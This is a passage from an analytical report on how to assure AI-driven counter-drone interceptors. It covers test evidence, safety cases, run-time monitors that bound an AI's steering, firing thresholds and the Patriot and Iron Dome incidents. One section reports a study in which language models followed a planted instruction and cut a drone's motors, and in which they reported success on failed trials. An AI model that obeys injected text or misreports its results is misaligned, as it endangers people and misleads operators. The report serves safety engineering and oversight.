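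However, 30,000 simulated flights without a failure support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 only inside the simulator. If the simulated helicopter stands out too sharply against the sky, it does so in all 30,000 flights, and running more won't reveal the problem. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) warns that AI can respond to different features of the data than a person does. An engineer therefore can't judge realism just by looking, because an image that seems natural may still differ from real footage in ways that affect the model.

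The example base could recreate some of its real test flights in the simulator and compare the software's output in both. If the software loses the target in real fog but follows it easily in simulated fog, the engineers should disregard the simulator's results for fog. Simulation is generally more useful for finding failures than for showing that there are none, because a test crew can try to reproduce a simulated failure with a real camera.

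### Project SCOUT and other recent experiments

Project SCOUT, which a team at Drexel University published in September 2026, is one of the better-documented recent experiments. Its defending drone carries its own camera and computer and needs no ground equipment. Like a goalkeeper, it moves sideways and up or down to stay in front of an incoming drone.

The team first trained its detector on the four existing collections, then on its own images of the target, a small quadcopter called the DJI Neo. A pilot steered the target by hand during flights in an indoor hall. In one 104.5 s flight, 3,065 of the system's 3,326 messages (92.2%) contained a valid detection.

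The percentage alone doesn't show how the 261 failures were distributed. At that message rate, they add up to about 8 s. They would hardly matter if they were scattered through the flight, but if they happened in a row, they would last for most of an interceptor's 12.5 s flight at the example base.

A separate test used 1,827 frames. The detector accepted even very doubtful detections, including 30 false ones. A filter then rejected any detection too far from the last accepted position, unless its confidence score was higher than those of the previous ten. This removed all 30 false detections and only one real one.

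The filter is a simple and effective way to stop the interceptor following brief false detections. But because it keeps the software on its current target, it won't correct a wrong initial choice, and a false detection with high confidence can still get through. If the system has no valid detection for half a second, it drops the target and starts again. The only other drone in the hall was the correct target, but over an airfield the system could pick up a different aircraft.

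| | SCOUT | The example base |
|---|---|---|
| Space | A hall of 20 × 40 × 5 m | Open sky, with detection at 5 km |
| Target | One model of drone, included in the training images | Several types, some of them new |
| Defender's speed | At most 1.6 m/s sideways and 2 m/s vertically | 80 m/s |
| Other aircraft | None | Helicopters, airliners, friendly drones |
| Conditions | Indoor lighting | Night, glare, fog and rain |

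The difference in speed is especially important. The longest gap between messages in the flight was about 0.1 s. At the example base, an interceptor and a 50 m/s drone meeting head-on close at 130 m/s, so they would get 13 m closer during such a gap. They would close a distance equal to the length of the hall in 0.3 s. Yousuf and colleagues also found that the software's confidence fell at close range, as the target blurred and changed size quickly. This would happen just before impact, when the operator can no longer abort.

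The team acknowledges that it tested only indoors and has no figures for how often the defender blocked the target. It made several flights but gave detailed results for one. Even if that flight counts as a success, it only supports a failure rate below 95%. The experiment is good evidence that a small onboard computer can detect and follow a drone quickly enough to steer by, but it provides very little evidence about whether the system would avoid pursuing a helicopter.

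Yousuf and colleagues review an earlier system that chased targets at up to 1.5 m/s but often lost them in cluttered scenes, where its detection accuracy fell to 77%.

In a simulation study from a Ukrainian air force university, image software recognised drones and aircraft with up to 94.3% accuracy in standard weather and 86.7% in fog or rain (Volkov, Brechka and colleagues, 2026, *Review and Simulation-Based Analysis of Artificial Intelligence for Detection and Response*). The error rate more than doubled in fog or rain, from 5.7% to 13.3%. After retraining on new samples, average accuracy was 91.5%. If that average weights good and bad weather equally, the equivalent figure before retraining was 90.5%, so the improvement could be as small as one percentage point.

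Volkov and colleagues also report a false-alarm rate of 5.6% for models that combine several sensors. If this means that the software flags 5.6% of harmless tracks, the example base, with one real attacker in every 1,000 tracks, would get about 56 false alarms for each attacker. The study used synthetic data and public image collections, and included no combat testing. One collection consists of photographs taken from above, whereas cameras at an air base point up at their targets. The drop in fog may well be larger or smaller at a real site, though it would be surprising if there were none.

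### Building a safety argument with AMLAS

Neither a test score nor a pile of flight records is enough to justify using the software. The base also needs a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The University of York developed the best-known method for building the part that covers a learned model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out the first version, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, published it in a peer-reviewed journal with a worked example. It has six stages:

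| Stage | What engineers have to establish | At the example base |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Where the model will work and which hazards it could cause | The interceptor might follow a rescue helicopter |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits that address those hazards | The model labels a crewed aircraft as a drone in fewer than 1% of approaches |
| 3. Data | Images that are suitable for training and testing | Pictures from the interceptor's own camera, including helicopters at night |
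| 4. Learning | Good reasons for the choice of model and settings | A record of how developers balanced misses against false alarms |
| 5. Verification | Results on images that the developers did not use | A separate team tests 300 new approaches |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets its limits inside the real system | The team repeats tests on the interceptor's own computer |

A safety requirement can easily lose its meaning in the second stage. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. Within 80 m, the software must find a sign in 95% of frames, and it must report a nonexistent sign in less than 1% of frames. At 32 frames a second, 1% would be one false sign about every three seconds, so the car has to combine several frames before it brakes.

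They then turn these limits into a single score of at least 0.90 for mean average precision, which combines missed objects, false detections and errors in position. A single score is convenient, but it doesn't show whether a model tends to miss drones or misidentify helicopters, which are very different failures for an interceptor. It also depends on how strictly errors in position are treated. SCOUT's detector scored 0.955 on a lenient version and 0.824 on a stricter one, so it would pass a limit of 0.90 only on the lenient version. The example base should keep a separate limit for each dangerous mistake.

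The operating conditions must be ones that someone can check before launch. For example, if tests show that the model becomes unreliable when visibility falls below 3 km, the base needs a visibility sensor and a rule against launching below that limit. Paterson and colleagues describe a way to find such limits by adding more and more fog to test images until the model fails its requirement.

### Data and independent tests

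AMLAS and JSP 936 use the same four criteria for data. The data should be relevant to the place of use, cover the full range of conditions, have accurate labels and contain enough of each kind of object. The UK Ministry of Defence took the criteria in JSP 936 from an earlier paper that two of the AMLAS team had co-written, so the agreement is not independent support for them.

Even excellent training data may not suit the site where a model will be used. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the United Kingdom became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which will let it train military AI on battlefield data. Such data should help a model recognise attack drones in real conditions. It may be much less useful for teaching the model to recognise airliners on approach or a hobby drone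 over a car park, which an air base near a civil airport must avoid hitting. Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and for openness about how the military uses AI.

JSP 936 requires separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification by another team. Where possible, the verification team should collect its own data. Splitting one collection at random is a poor substitute, since nearly identical frames from the same video can end up in both the training and verification sets. The model may then score well on the verification images because it was trained on near copies of them. SCOUT's validation images came from the same set of 3,931 pictures as its extra training images, so its score of 0.955 is weak evidence of how it would perform on other drones or in other places.

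The verification team should also test the model on more of the difficult but realistic cases than would normally occur, as Paterson and colleagues recommend. One example is fog combined with low light and a partly hidden object. The model will probably fail more often on this collection than in normal use, so the team needs a second collection, with ordinary conditions in ordinary proportions, to estimate everyday performance.

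### Known failures

JSP 936 requires developers to supply enough information for others to judge a model's risks, and recommends including the model's known errors and weaknesses. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the UK's defence laboratory, advises that a team with no negative evidence probably hasn't looked hard enough.

A useful entry for the example base might read, "Labels large gulls as drones in 6 of 80 approaches at dusk, within 300 m." Staff could then require a thermal camera check at dusk. "Performance may degrade in poor light" is much less useful because staff can't tell when it applies.

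The directive also requires developers to show that the AI behaves safely outside the conditions it was designed for. At the base, testers might show the model a hot-air balloon or images taken through a dirty lens. The software should report that it can't identify the object, and a confident answer would count as a failure even if it were correct.

### Limits and criticisms

Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that describing every condition in an open environment is very difficult, and that complete test coverage is unlikely for most real systems. Mathematical proof can sometimes fill part of the gap, for example by showing that small changes to an image will not alter its label. These methods do not yet work on models as large as those many industries use. AMLAS also assumes that engineers have already identified the right safety requirements for the whole system. If the base's STPA team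 overlooked the rescue helicopter, the AMLAS argument could be complete and still omit the helicopter.

Assessors may also disagree about whether an argument is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report on workshops with people involved in certification, identifies the lack of objective criteria as a problem, because different auditors should ideally reach the same result. Judging an argument also takes expertise in both safety and data science, which a single base is unlikely to have.

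A more practical problem with JSP 936 is that many of its supporting tools are still in development. For that reason, the current public version, 1.1, from November 2024, is described in its cover note as an "aiming point". The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a revision is due. The second part, an ethical risk assessment toolkit, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence AI teams. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook that helps to fill the gap. According to Whittaker in *AI and Defence*, it includes templates for recording each model's purpose, performance and limitations, and separate ones for the system around it.

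Critics think this is still too little. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who found eight areas of difficulty, including how to judge whether evidence and argument are adequate. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* objects that the duty to monitor AI in service does not yet translate into concrete contract terms, even though a system that tested well can fail six months later. The example base could address part of this by writing the 300 approaches, the separate verification team and the list of known failures into the purchase contract.

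Under the directive, AI "must not be adopted" where the uncertainty is too great. The base could apply this rule to each function separately. Its engineers might have enough evidence to let the software follow a target that the operator has confirmed, but not enough to let it choose again after losing that target. In that case, the interceptor should break off if it loses the target.

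## Limiting what the interceptor can do in flight

The example base can't fly enough tests to show that the image model never picks the wrong aircraft. Its engineers can still limit the consequences of a wrong pick by putting a run-time monitor between the AI and the steering. The monitor is a simple, separately checked component that blocks or replaces unsafe commands from the AI. It doesn't recognise or catch drones, so it can be small enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

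### What the monitor checks

The interceptor's AI proposes a new course many times a second. Before each command reaches the steering, the monitor checks that:

1. After the command, the interceptor will still be able to stay out of forbidden airspace, such as the airport's approach path.
2. The track's latest identity label still permits an attack.
3. The interceptor holds a current authorisation for this track, and nobody has withdrawn it. In veto mode, the monitor looks for a stop order instead.

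If the command passes all three checks, the monitor leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes a safe response that engineers chose in advance, such as turning away, and alerts the operator.

Aviation already has a standard for using a monitor to limit a complex function in flight. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, which includes most learned models. It presents in-flight monitoring as an alternative to assuring the complex function at the design stage. The owner still has to assure the monitor, but that is a much smaller job.

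The monitor does not stop an attack on a rescue helicopter in permitted airspace if the command system has mislabelled the helicopter as a target, because the attack passes all three checks.

### What the monitor must not share with the AI

A monitor gives little protection against a fault that affects it and the AI at the same time. The table gives three examples.

| Shared part | How both fail together | Separation at the example base |
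|---|---|---|
| Position sensor | The satellite receiver is 200 m out. The AI flies into the approach path, and the monitor calculates that it is still outside. | The monitor also uses the ground radar's track of the interceptor, and turns it away if the two positions differ by more than 30 m |
| Power | A drop in voltage restarts both computers in mid-flight | The monitor has its own battery, and the steering starts the safe response if the monitor stops sending signals |
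| Code | Both use the same map software, which confuses true and magnetic north | A separate team writes the monitor's code and checks its map against the airport's |

All steering commands must also pass through the monitor. If a maintenance link can send commands directly to the motors, those commands go unchecked.

The target's identity is the hardest information for the monitor to get independently. An interceptor can measure its own position, but its information about who owns the target usually comes from the command system that proposed the attack. The base could send IFF replies and air traffic control's list of known flights to the monitor by a separate route. This would catch some labelling errors, but not if the aircraft had a broken transponder and wasn't on the list. A monitor can therefore keep an interceptor out of an area much more reliably than it can prevent an attack on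 the wrong aircraft.

### The mathematics of a boundary

Let *h* be the distance to a forbidden boundary, and d*h*/d*t* the rate at which that distance changes, which is negative when the interceptor is approaching. One common rule is:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

If engineers set the constant α to 0.5 per second, the interceptor may approach the boundary at up to 50 m/s when it is 100 m away and 20 m/s when it is 40 m away. At the boundary, it may not approach any further. An interceptor that always obeys the rule stays at least *h*(0)e^(−α*t*) from the boundary, a distance that shrinks over time but never reaches zero. If it started 100 m away, it would still be at least about 37 m away after two seconds.

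A function *h* counts as a control barrier function only if the aircraft can always obey the rule with the controls it has. A quadcopter can obey it by braking, but at 50 m/s and 100 m away, it would have to brake at 25 m/s², about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity. If its motors can't brake that hard, engineers choose a smaller α, so that the quadcopter starts slowing down further away.

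The example base's interceptor can't slow down much without falling out of the sky, so it has to turn. Its turning radius is its speed squared divided by its sideways acceleration:

(80 m/s)² ÷ 40 m/s² = 160 m

An interceptor flying straight at the boundary at 80 m/s must start its hardest turn at least 160 m away to avoid crossing it. The rule with α = 0.5 also begins to limit approach speed at 160 m, but an interceptor that starts turning there can't stay within the limit, because a turn reduces approach speed very little at first. One second into the turn, it is 83 m from the boundary and still approaching at 70 m/s, while the rule allows only 42 m/s.

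Distance alone is therefore the wrong *h* for this aircraft. Engineers can instead use the distance that would be left over after the hardest possible turn away:

*h* = distance to boundary − 160 m × (1 − sin θ)

Here θ is the angle between the interceptor's course and a course straight at the boundary. This *h* stays constant during the hardest turn away from the boundary, so the interceptor always has a command that obeys the rule.

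The base also has to allow for delay and measurement error. If the interceptor travels 40 m in the 0.5 s before it begins its turn, and its position could be 30 m out, a head-on approach to the boundary needs 160 + 40 + 30 = 230 m. An approach at 60 degrees from head-on needs about 71 m, so a monitor that takes the course into account can allow more interceptions near the boundary than a fixed 230 m strip would.

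A faster interceptor needs more room to turn. At 370 km/h and the same sideways acceleration, the turning radius is 264 m. A moving boundary, such as a protected zone around a helicopter, is harder to enforce. The head-on turn takes 3.1 s, during which a helicopter flying towards the interceptor at 60 m/s covers nearly 190 m. The monitor has to add that distance to the room it allows for the turn, which requires the helicopter's current position and speed.

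### Flight tests on an F-16

The best flight evidence for this kind of monitor comes from a crewed jet. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a system called Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 used to test autonomy software.

Guardrails uses a more general version of the leftover-distance idea. It predicts what would happen if the jet began a level 180-degree turn immediately, and finds the smallest margin to any limit during that turn. It then blends the pilot's command with the turn:

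Command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup turn, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

Here *h* is the smallest margin, and the constant β sets how close to a limit Guardrails begins to intervene. λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup turn takes over completely.

Over five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to fly through a virtual fence, leave a band of permitted altitudes and pull more than 4 g. The jet stayed inside the fence and the altitude band in all 14 tests. It exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because the model in Guardrails simplifies how the jet's controls respond. When the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the jet bobbed up and down as control shifted back and forth.

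The overshoot was harmless, but it shows that the mathematical guarantee applies to a model of the aircraft, which the real aircraft may not match. Guardrails' model also ignores wind. If the example base's interceptor could turn at only 36 m/s² instead of 40, its turning radius would be 178 m, and without a safety margin it would cross the boundary by 18 m.

The jet can fly under AI control, but a human pilot gave the commands in every test. The tests therefore show that the monitor can restrain a pilot who is trying to break the limits, but not which unsafe commands an AI would give or how quickly it would change them. Fourteen successes alone would only support a failure rate below about 20%. Singletary and colleagues list avoiding other aircraft as future work, and Guardrails doesn't check identity or authority. Singletary also runs a company that is developing the technology commercially.

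Guardrails returns control once the pilot steers away from the limit, which makes sense with a person on board. On an interceptor, the AI might turn straight back towards the same target. The base's monitor should therefore keep control after intervening until the operator gives a new authorisation.

### A monitor for a language model's commands

In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connected language models to drones through a server that checks every command. The server treats the model's commands as untrusted and enforces fixed rules, including limits on altitude and speed and a geofence (a boundary the drone may not cross).

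In 110 simulated trials, models received orders to fly a drone to a point 50 km away, well outside the geofence. They declined in 48 trials and issued the command in the other 62, and the server rejected it every time. With similar software that had no geofence, the drone left the permitted area in 9 of 30 trials. The checks added a median of 0.12 ms to each command, which is too short a delay to justify leaving them out.

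Another safeguard required the model to confirm dangerous commands, such as cutting the motors, by returning a one-time code sent by the server. It failed when the researchers planted an instruction to cut the motors in the text given to the models. Some models followed the instruction, returned the code and cut the simulated drone's motors. The code stopped accidental and forged commands, but it could not restrain these models because they could read it and send it back.

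At the example base, the interceptor's AI must therefore not be able to create, renew or pass on an authorisation. The monitor should receive each authorisation directly from the command link. It should also report directly to the operator, because the language models reported success in 62 of the 124 failed trials. The screen should show "broken off" only when the interceptor's measured course confirms it.

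The geofence results are encouraging but narrow. All 62 refused commands came from the same mission, and a point 50 km away is a much easier case than a course that just clips a corner of the geofence. The geofence was two-dimensional, and a command from another ground program would have bypassed the server. Testing also found mistakes in the safety software, including an altitude check that could have hidden a geofence breach. The real drones flew in netted cages, no faster than 2 m/s and no higher than 3 m.

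Ramos Silva and Burke name two differences between their prototype and F3269. The standard requires developers to build the monitor to a level of assurance set by a formal safety assessment, which Ramos Silva and Burke did not do. It also has the monitor hand control to a recovery function, whereas their monitor mostly rejects the command. A quadcopter can hover after a command is rejected, but an interceptor at 80 m/s would keep flying on its previous course, possibly towards the boundary. The backup turn in Guardrails is closer to the standard's recovery function and to what an interceptor needs.

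### Choosing a safe response

The monitor needs a response for each kind of problem. The table lists three possible responses to four events, and a way each can go wrong.

| Event | Continue | Turn away to a holding area | End the flight at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link lost | An abort never arrives, and the interceptor hits a friendly aircraft | With less than 2 s to go, it is too late to turn clear, so the base may lose the interception without making anyone safer | The interceptor comes down on a car park |
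| Track lost | The interceptor picks up a different aircraft | A brief flicker in the camera image lets an attacker through | The same flicker brings the interceptor down over houses |
| Identity changes to friendly | The interceptor attacks a friendly aircraft | The usual turn crosses that aircraft's path | The interceptor breaks up beside that aircraft |
| Target nears a forbidden zone | The interceptor follows it in | The holding area is on the far side of the zone | The wreckage carries on into the zone |

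Every response is dangerous in at least one case, so a single "fail-safe" button or setting won't do. The example base could use these rules:

- If the link is lost, turn away, unless there are less than 2 s to go.
- If the track is lost, continue towards the predicted position for up to 0.5 s, then turn away. Never choose another target.
- If the identity changes to friendly, turn away immediately, on the side that takes the interceptor clear of the aircraft's path.
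- If the target nears a forbidden zone, turn away while there is still room, towards a holding area on the same side.

The 0.5 s limit lets the software continue through a short gap in the images. Even if the drone turned at twice the acceleration of gravity, its predicted position would be only about 2.5 m off after 0.5 s. The 2 s exception applies only to a lost link, because the target is still presumably an attacker. If the target turns out to be friendly, even a late turn by the interceptor might avoid hitting it.

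The rules also need an order of priority, because two events can happen together. The boundary check should come first, so that an interceptor turning away from a friendly aircraft doesn't fly into the approach path. The interceptor could store two or three holding areas, and the monitor would choose one it can reach without crossing a zone. The interceptor would also need a prepared landing place, because its battery won't last long.

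The monitor also has to decide when a link counts as lost. If it waits for 1 s of silence, it won't detect a failure in the last 3 s of flight until it is too late for the interceptor to turn clear. A shorter wait would reduce that 3 s period, but the monitor would also abandon more interceptions because of momentary radio dropouts.

Some other weapons can continue an attack after losing their radio link. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the Ukrainian drones that struck Russian airfields in June 2025 could do this. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could also do so once an operator had selected a target. Continuing may be reasonable over an enemy airfield, but it is much harder to justify beside a civil airport.

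The ban on choosing another target also bears on how the Pentagon classifies the interceptor. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense directive, sets guidelines to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An interceptor that loses its target drone and picks another by itself would probably fall outside that definition. The wording may change, because the White House has ordered a review of the directive.

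Ending the flight by remote command is also not fully dependable. In July 2018, Israel fired two David's Sling interceptors at Syrian missiles that seemed to be heading for its territory, then calculated that the missiles would land in Syria. Molenda (2018), in *Israel Fires David's Sling in Combat for First Time*, reports that both interceptors were ordered to self-destruct, and that one did so while the other reportedly landed in Syria. The Times of Israel's *IDF defends failed attempt to down Syrian missiles* (2018) instead describes one interceptor as redirected away from its target. The army kept the technical reasons secret, so it is unclear whether the other interceptor failed to receive an order or failed to carry it out.

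Automatic self-destruction may also fail. Janes describes a Syrian S-200 anti-aircraft missile that flew on into Israel, although that type is supposed to self-destruct if it doesn't find a target. The example base should therefore plan its airspace assuming that an interceptor will sometimes keep flying.

### Firing thresholds as safety settings

The distances and waiting times in these rules are adjustable settings, as is the threshold at which the command system treats a track as an attack. Changing that threshold can matter as much as changing the software.

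On 25 March 2018, Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, launched interceptors at machine-gun fire from a Hamas exercise in Gaza when no rockets were in the air. *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) gives the number of interceptors as 10, while *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* (Gross) gives it as about 20.

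At first, defence sources suspected that another sensor had malfunctioned, according to the Jewish Chronicle's *Iron Dome detected machine gun fire across the border, officials say* (2018). Later that day, Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, said there had been no human or technical error. According to Ahronheim, he said the military had made the system more sensitive because of demonstrations planned in Gaza. The system then classified the gunfire as a ballistic launch towards the community of Zikim. The Jewish Press quotes him as saying that the system "was and is over-sensitive", in line with the military's assessment of the situation.

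A deliberate change of setting is therefore the best-supported cause. But the reports all rely on Haimovich's account, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and he was defending his own unit. An earlier incident makes the explanation more plausible. Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) reported that the system launched an interceptor in response to gunfire in November 2015, after upgrades had made it highly sensitive.

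The battery commander took part in the 2018 decision, and Haimovich said the commander had acted correctly. Zitun's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* reports that there were only five seconds to decide. The commander had little chance of correcting for a threshold that someone had changed earlier. The interceptors destroyed themselves when they found no target, but the false alarm still sent thousands of people to shelters, and Israeli tanks fired at two Hamas positions in response.

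The right threshold depends on the situation. Suppose the example base lowers its threshold so that the software flags 99.9% of attackers instead of 99%, but also flags 5% of harmless tracks instead of 1%. The table shows the effect over 100,000 tracks.

| Situation | Extra attackers flagged | Extra false alarms | Extra false alarms per extra attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period, 1 track in 1,000 hostile | 0.9 | 3,996 | 4,440 |
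| Raid, 1 track in 10 hostile | 90 | 3,600 | 40 |

The lower threshold might be sensible during a raid, but on an ordinary day it would give the operator thousands more chances to approve a wrong shot. Haimovich preferred unnecessary launches in peacetime to any risk to civilians on the ground. The example base can't simply copy that choice, because an unnecessary launch there itself endangers civilians.

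The base should treat every threshold as a safety setting with an approved range that the operator can't override from the console. Anyone who changes a threshold should record the reason and an expiry time, after which the threshold returns to its normal value. The current value should stay on the operator's screen, as a known fault would.

Raising a threshold needs the same care, because it can let an attacker through. Israel National News reports on an inquiry into rockets from Gaza that Iron Dome did not engage. The inquiry blamed technical and operational factors, and ruled out human error and faults in the detection and warning systems. The published findings don't mention thresholds, so they don't show whether one was too high. If the example base recorded its settings with each engagement and each missed attack, its investigators could check whether a threshold was too high.

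## Giving operators enough control to stop a wrong engagement

The monitor in the interceptor can't detect when the command system has mislabelled an aircraft, so catching this is mainly the operator's job. Operators need enough time and evidence to notice the mistake, and a control that does what they expect. US Army Patriot crews lacked some or all of these when they shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

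### The Patriot losses of 2003

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the aircraft losses at the request of the general who ran the Army's air-defence centre.

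Patriot had a semi-automatic mode, which was an approval mode, and an automatic mode, which was a veto mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been an attacker, and in a nuclear war its owners would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode.

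That changed in 1991, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because there was too little time for people to take part in each step. The Army came home from the war very confident in the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the human problems of automation in air defence, but the developers and trainers he spoke to ignored the warning.

In 2003, a battery's software classified a Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

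Commanders then wanted a "second look" before any further shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had the crews put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This quickly added a human check without changing the software.

Some time later, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, which the director either didn't know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, and its own sensor found the F/A-18.

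Hawley's 2007 report instead says that the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The 2017 account is more detailed, and the difference affects the remedy. A better classifier might have prevented a misclassification, but for a false track the system needed to check whether anything was there. At the example base, the command system could recommend firing only at tracks that at least two sensors have detected.

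An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board already knew how the engagement had ended, and he doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at a jet. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get permission against a ballistic missile, so this largely took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

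### Few places to intervene

Hawley's main criticism of automatic mode is that it had few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence an engagement while the system ran it. Operators could stop the system, but they could do little to correct its assessment of one track without stopping the rest of the defence. The standby order had the same weakness because it held back every shot, including the right ones, and making a launcher ready released whatever engagement the software had waiting.

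Operators at the example base can intervene at several points. The table shows when each one occurs for a single drone flying at 180 km/h, assuming the operator authorises the engagement at the last useful moment.

| What the operator can do | Seconds after detection |
|---|---|
| Correct the track's identity label | 7–75 |
| Change the order in which tracks get attention | 7–56.5 |
| Approve or reject the engagement | 17–56.5 |
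| Cancel before the interceptor leaves | 56.5–64.5 |
| Abort in flight | 67.5–75 |

The interceptor launches at 67.5 s, but a cancellation can take 3 s to arrive, so a cancellation sent after 64.5 s may not take effect until the interceptor is in flight.

Each of these actions affects one track. An operator who becomes unsure about track 27 can hold fire on it while the base keeps defending against track 28. Correcting the label is especially useful because the monitor turns the interceptor away when a label changes to friendly, so the operator doesn't have to remember to abort separately.

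The base also needs to avoid repeating the confusion over "ready". Automated preparation powers up the launcher early, which would be dangerous in a veto mode that fires as soon as a launcher becomes available. In either mode, the launcher should therefore fire only on an order that is separate from preparation and names the track.

### Six drones at once

If six drones arrive together at the example base at 180 km/h, the operator has the same 39.5 s that the time budget gives for one. Each decision takes 12 s, so the operator can review only three drones in that time. In approval mode nobody engages the other three, and in veto mode the system engages them without a review.

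An operator in veto mode could keep reviewing after the system orders those launches. A fourth review would finish 65 s after detection, in time to abort, but a fifth would finish at 77 s, 2 s too late.

Faster drones leave less time for each decision.

| Drone speed | Decision time | Drones one operator can judge |
|---|---|---|
| 180 km/h | 39.5 s | 3 |
| 200 km/h | 31.5 s | 2 |
| 250 km/h | 17 s | 1 |
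| 350 km/h | 0.6 s | 0 |

Which mode does less harm depends on how likely the unreviewed tracks are to be attackers. In the raid used earlier to test the image software, 92% of the software's alarms were real. At that rate, three unreviewed alarms would include, on average, 2.75 attackers and 0.25 harmless objects. Approval mode would let the attackers through, while veto mode would put a harmless object at risk in about one such case in four. On a quiet day, when 9% of alarms are real, the same three alarms would include about 2.7 harmless objects. That probably overstates the number of harmless objects when six tracks arrive in formation, since the formation is itself evidence of an attack, but a flock of birds can also produce several alarms at once.

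The mode also determines which tracks the operator should check first. In approval mode, it makes sense to start with the most likely attackers, because the system won't engage them until someone approves. In veto mode, the operator should start with the tracks most likely to be friendly or civil, because the system will fire at anything the operator doesn't reach. A command system that always lists the most threatening track first therefore gives the wrong order in veto mode.

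Adding a second operator may not help, because the base's camera takes 10 s to turn to each track and classify it, and an operator must authorise an engagement within 56.5 s of detection.

| Track | Camera finishes | Decision, with two operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 s | Operator A, 17–29 s |
| 2 | 27 s | Operator B, 27–39 s |
| 3 | 37 s | Operator A, 37–49 s |
| 4 | 47 s | Operator B, 47–59 s, too late |

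With one camera, two operators can still judge only three drones. A second camera would let them judge all six. The automated preparation described earlier would do the same by cutting classification to 5 s and launch to 3 s. The two operators would then finish the sixth decision 53 s after detection, with 8.5 s to spare. The base should work out this timetable before hiring anyone.

One operator judging three drones has 3.5 s left over in the timetable, just over a second per decision to find the next track and shift attention to it. If this takes 2 s each time, the operator can judge only two drones. When two people share the work, the screen also has to show who has taken which track.

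An operator might also approve the six drones as a group. If they fly in a line at the same speed along a route that no civil aircraft uses, one decision of perhaps 20 s could cover them all. The approval should list the six track numbers rather than cover "everything in this sector", which could include a light aircraft that wanders in. If one of the six leaves the formation, the authorisation to engage it should lapse.

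### Automation bias

Operators with enough time to check a recommendation can still approve a wrong shot because they trust the recommendation. This is automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on automation and stop checking its output. If an operator approves every proposal, approval mode is almost the same as automatic fire.

Hawley doesn't put most of the blame on the Patriot crews, who did roughly what the Army had taught them to do. Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training and procedures didn't reflect this. The Army's culture encouraged "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army also trained crews largely through routine drills and put inexperienced people in key positions.

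This explanation is convincing, but Hawley had a personal stake in it because he had warned of the danger 11 years earlier. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions in 2004. It recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them on confusing cases that include "unbriefed surprises".

Later tests suggest the problem lasted well beyond the war. In 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested Patriot software upgrades, particularly when a test departed from its script. By then trainees were learning to question the system's classifications, but the Army had not lengthened their training much. These test incidents are stronger evidence than the two accidents alone, but they don't show how often operators accept a wrong recommendation.

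The example base could measure this with an experiment. Its trainers would take recorded tracks that the software had flagged and prepare three versions of each: one without a recommendation, one with a correct recommendation and one with a wrong one. Different operators would see different versions of the same track, so that nobody judged it twice. The trainers would run the test both at the start and near the end of a long, quiet shift.

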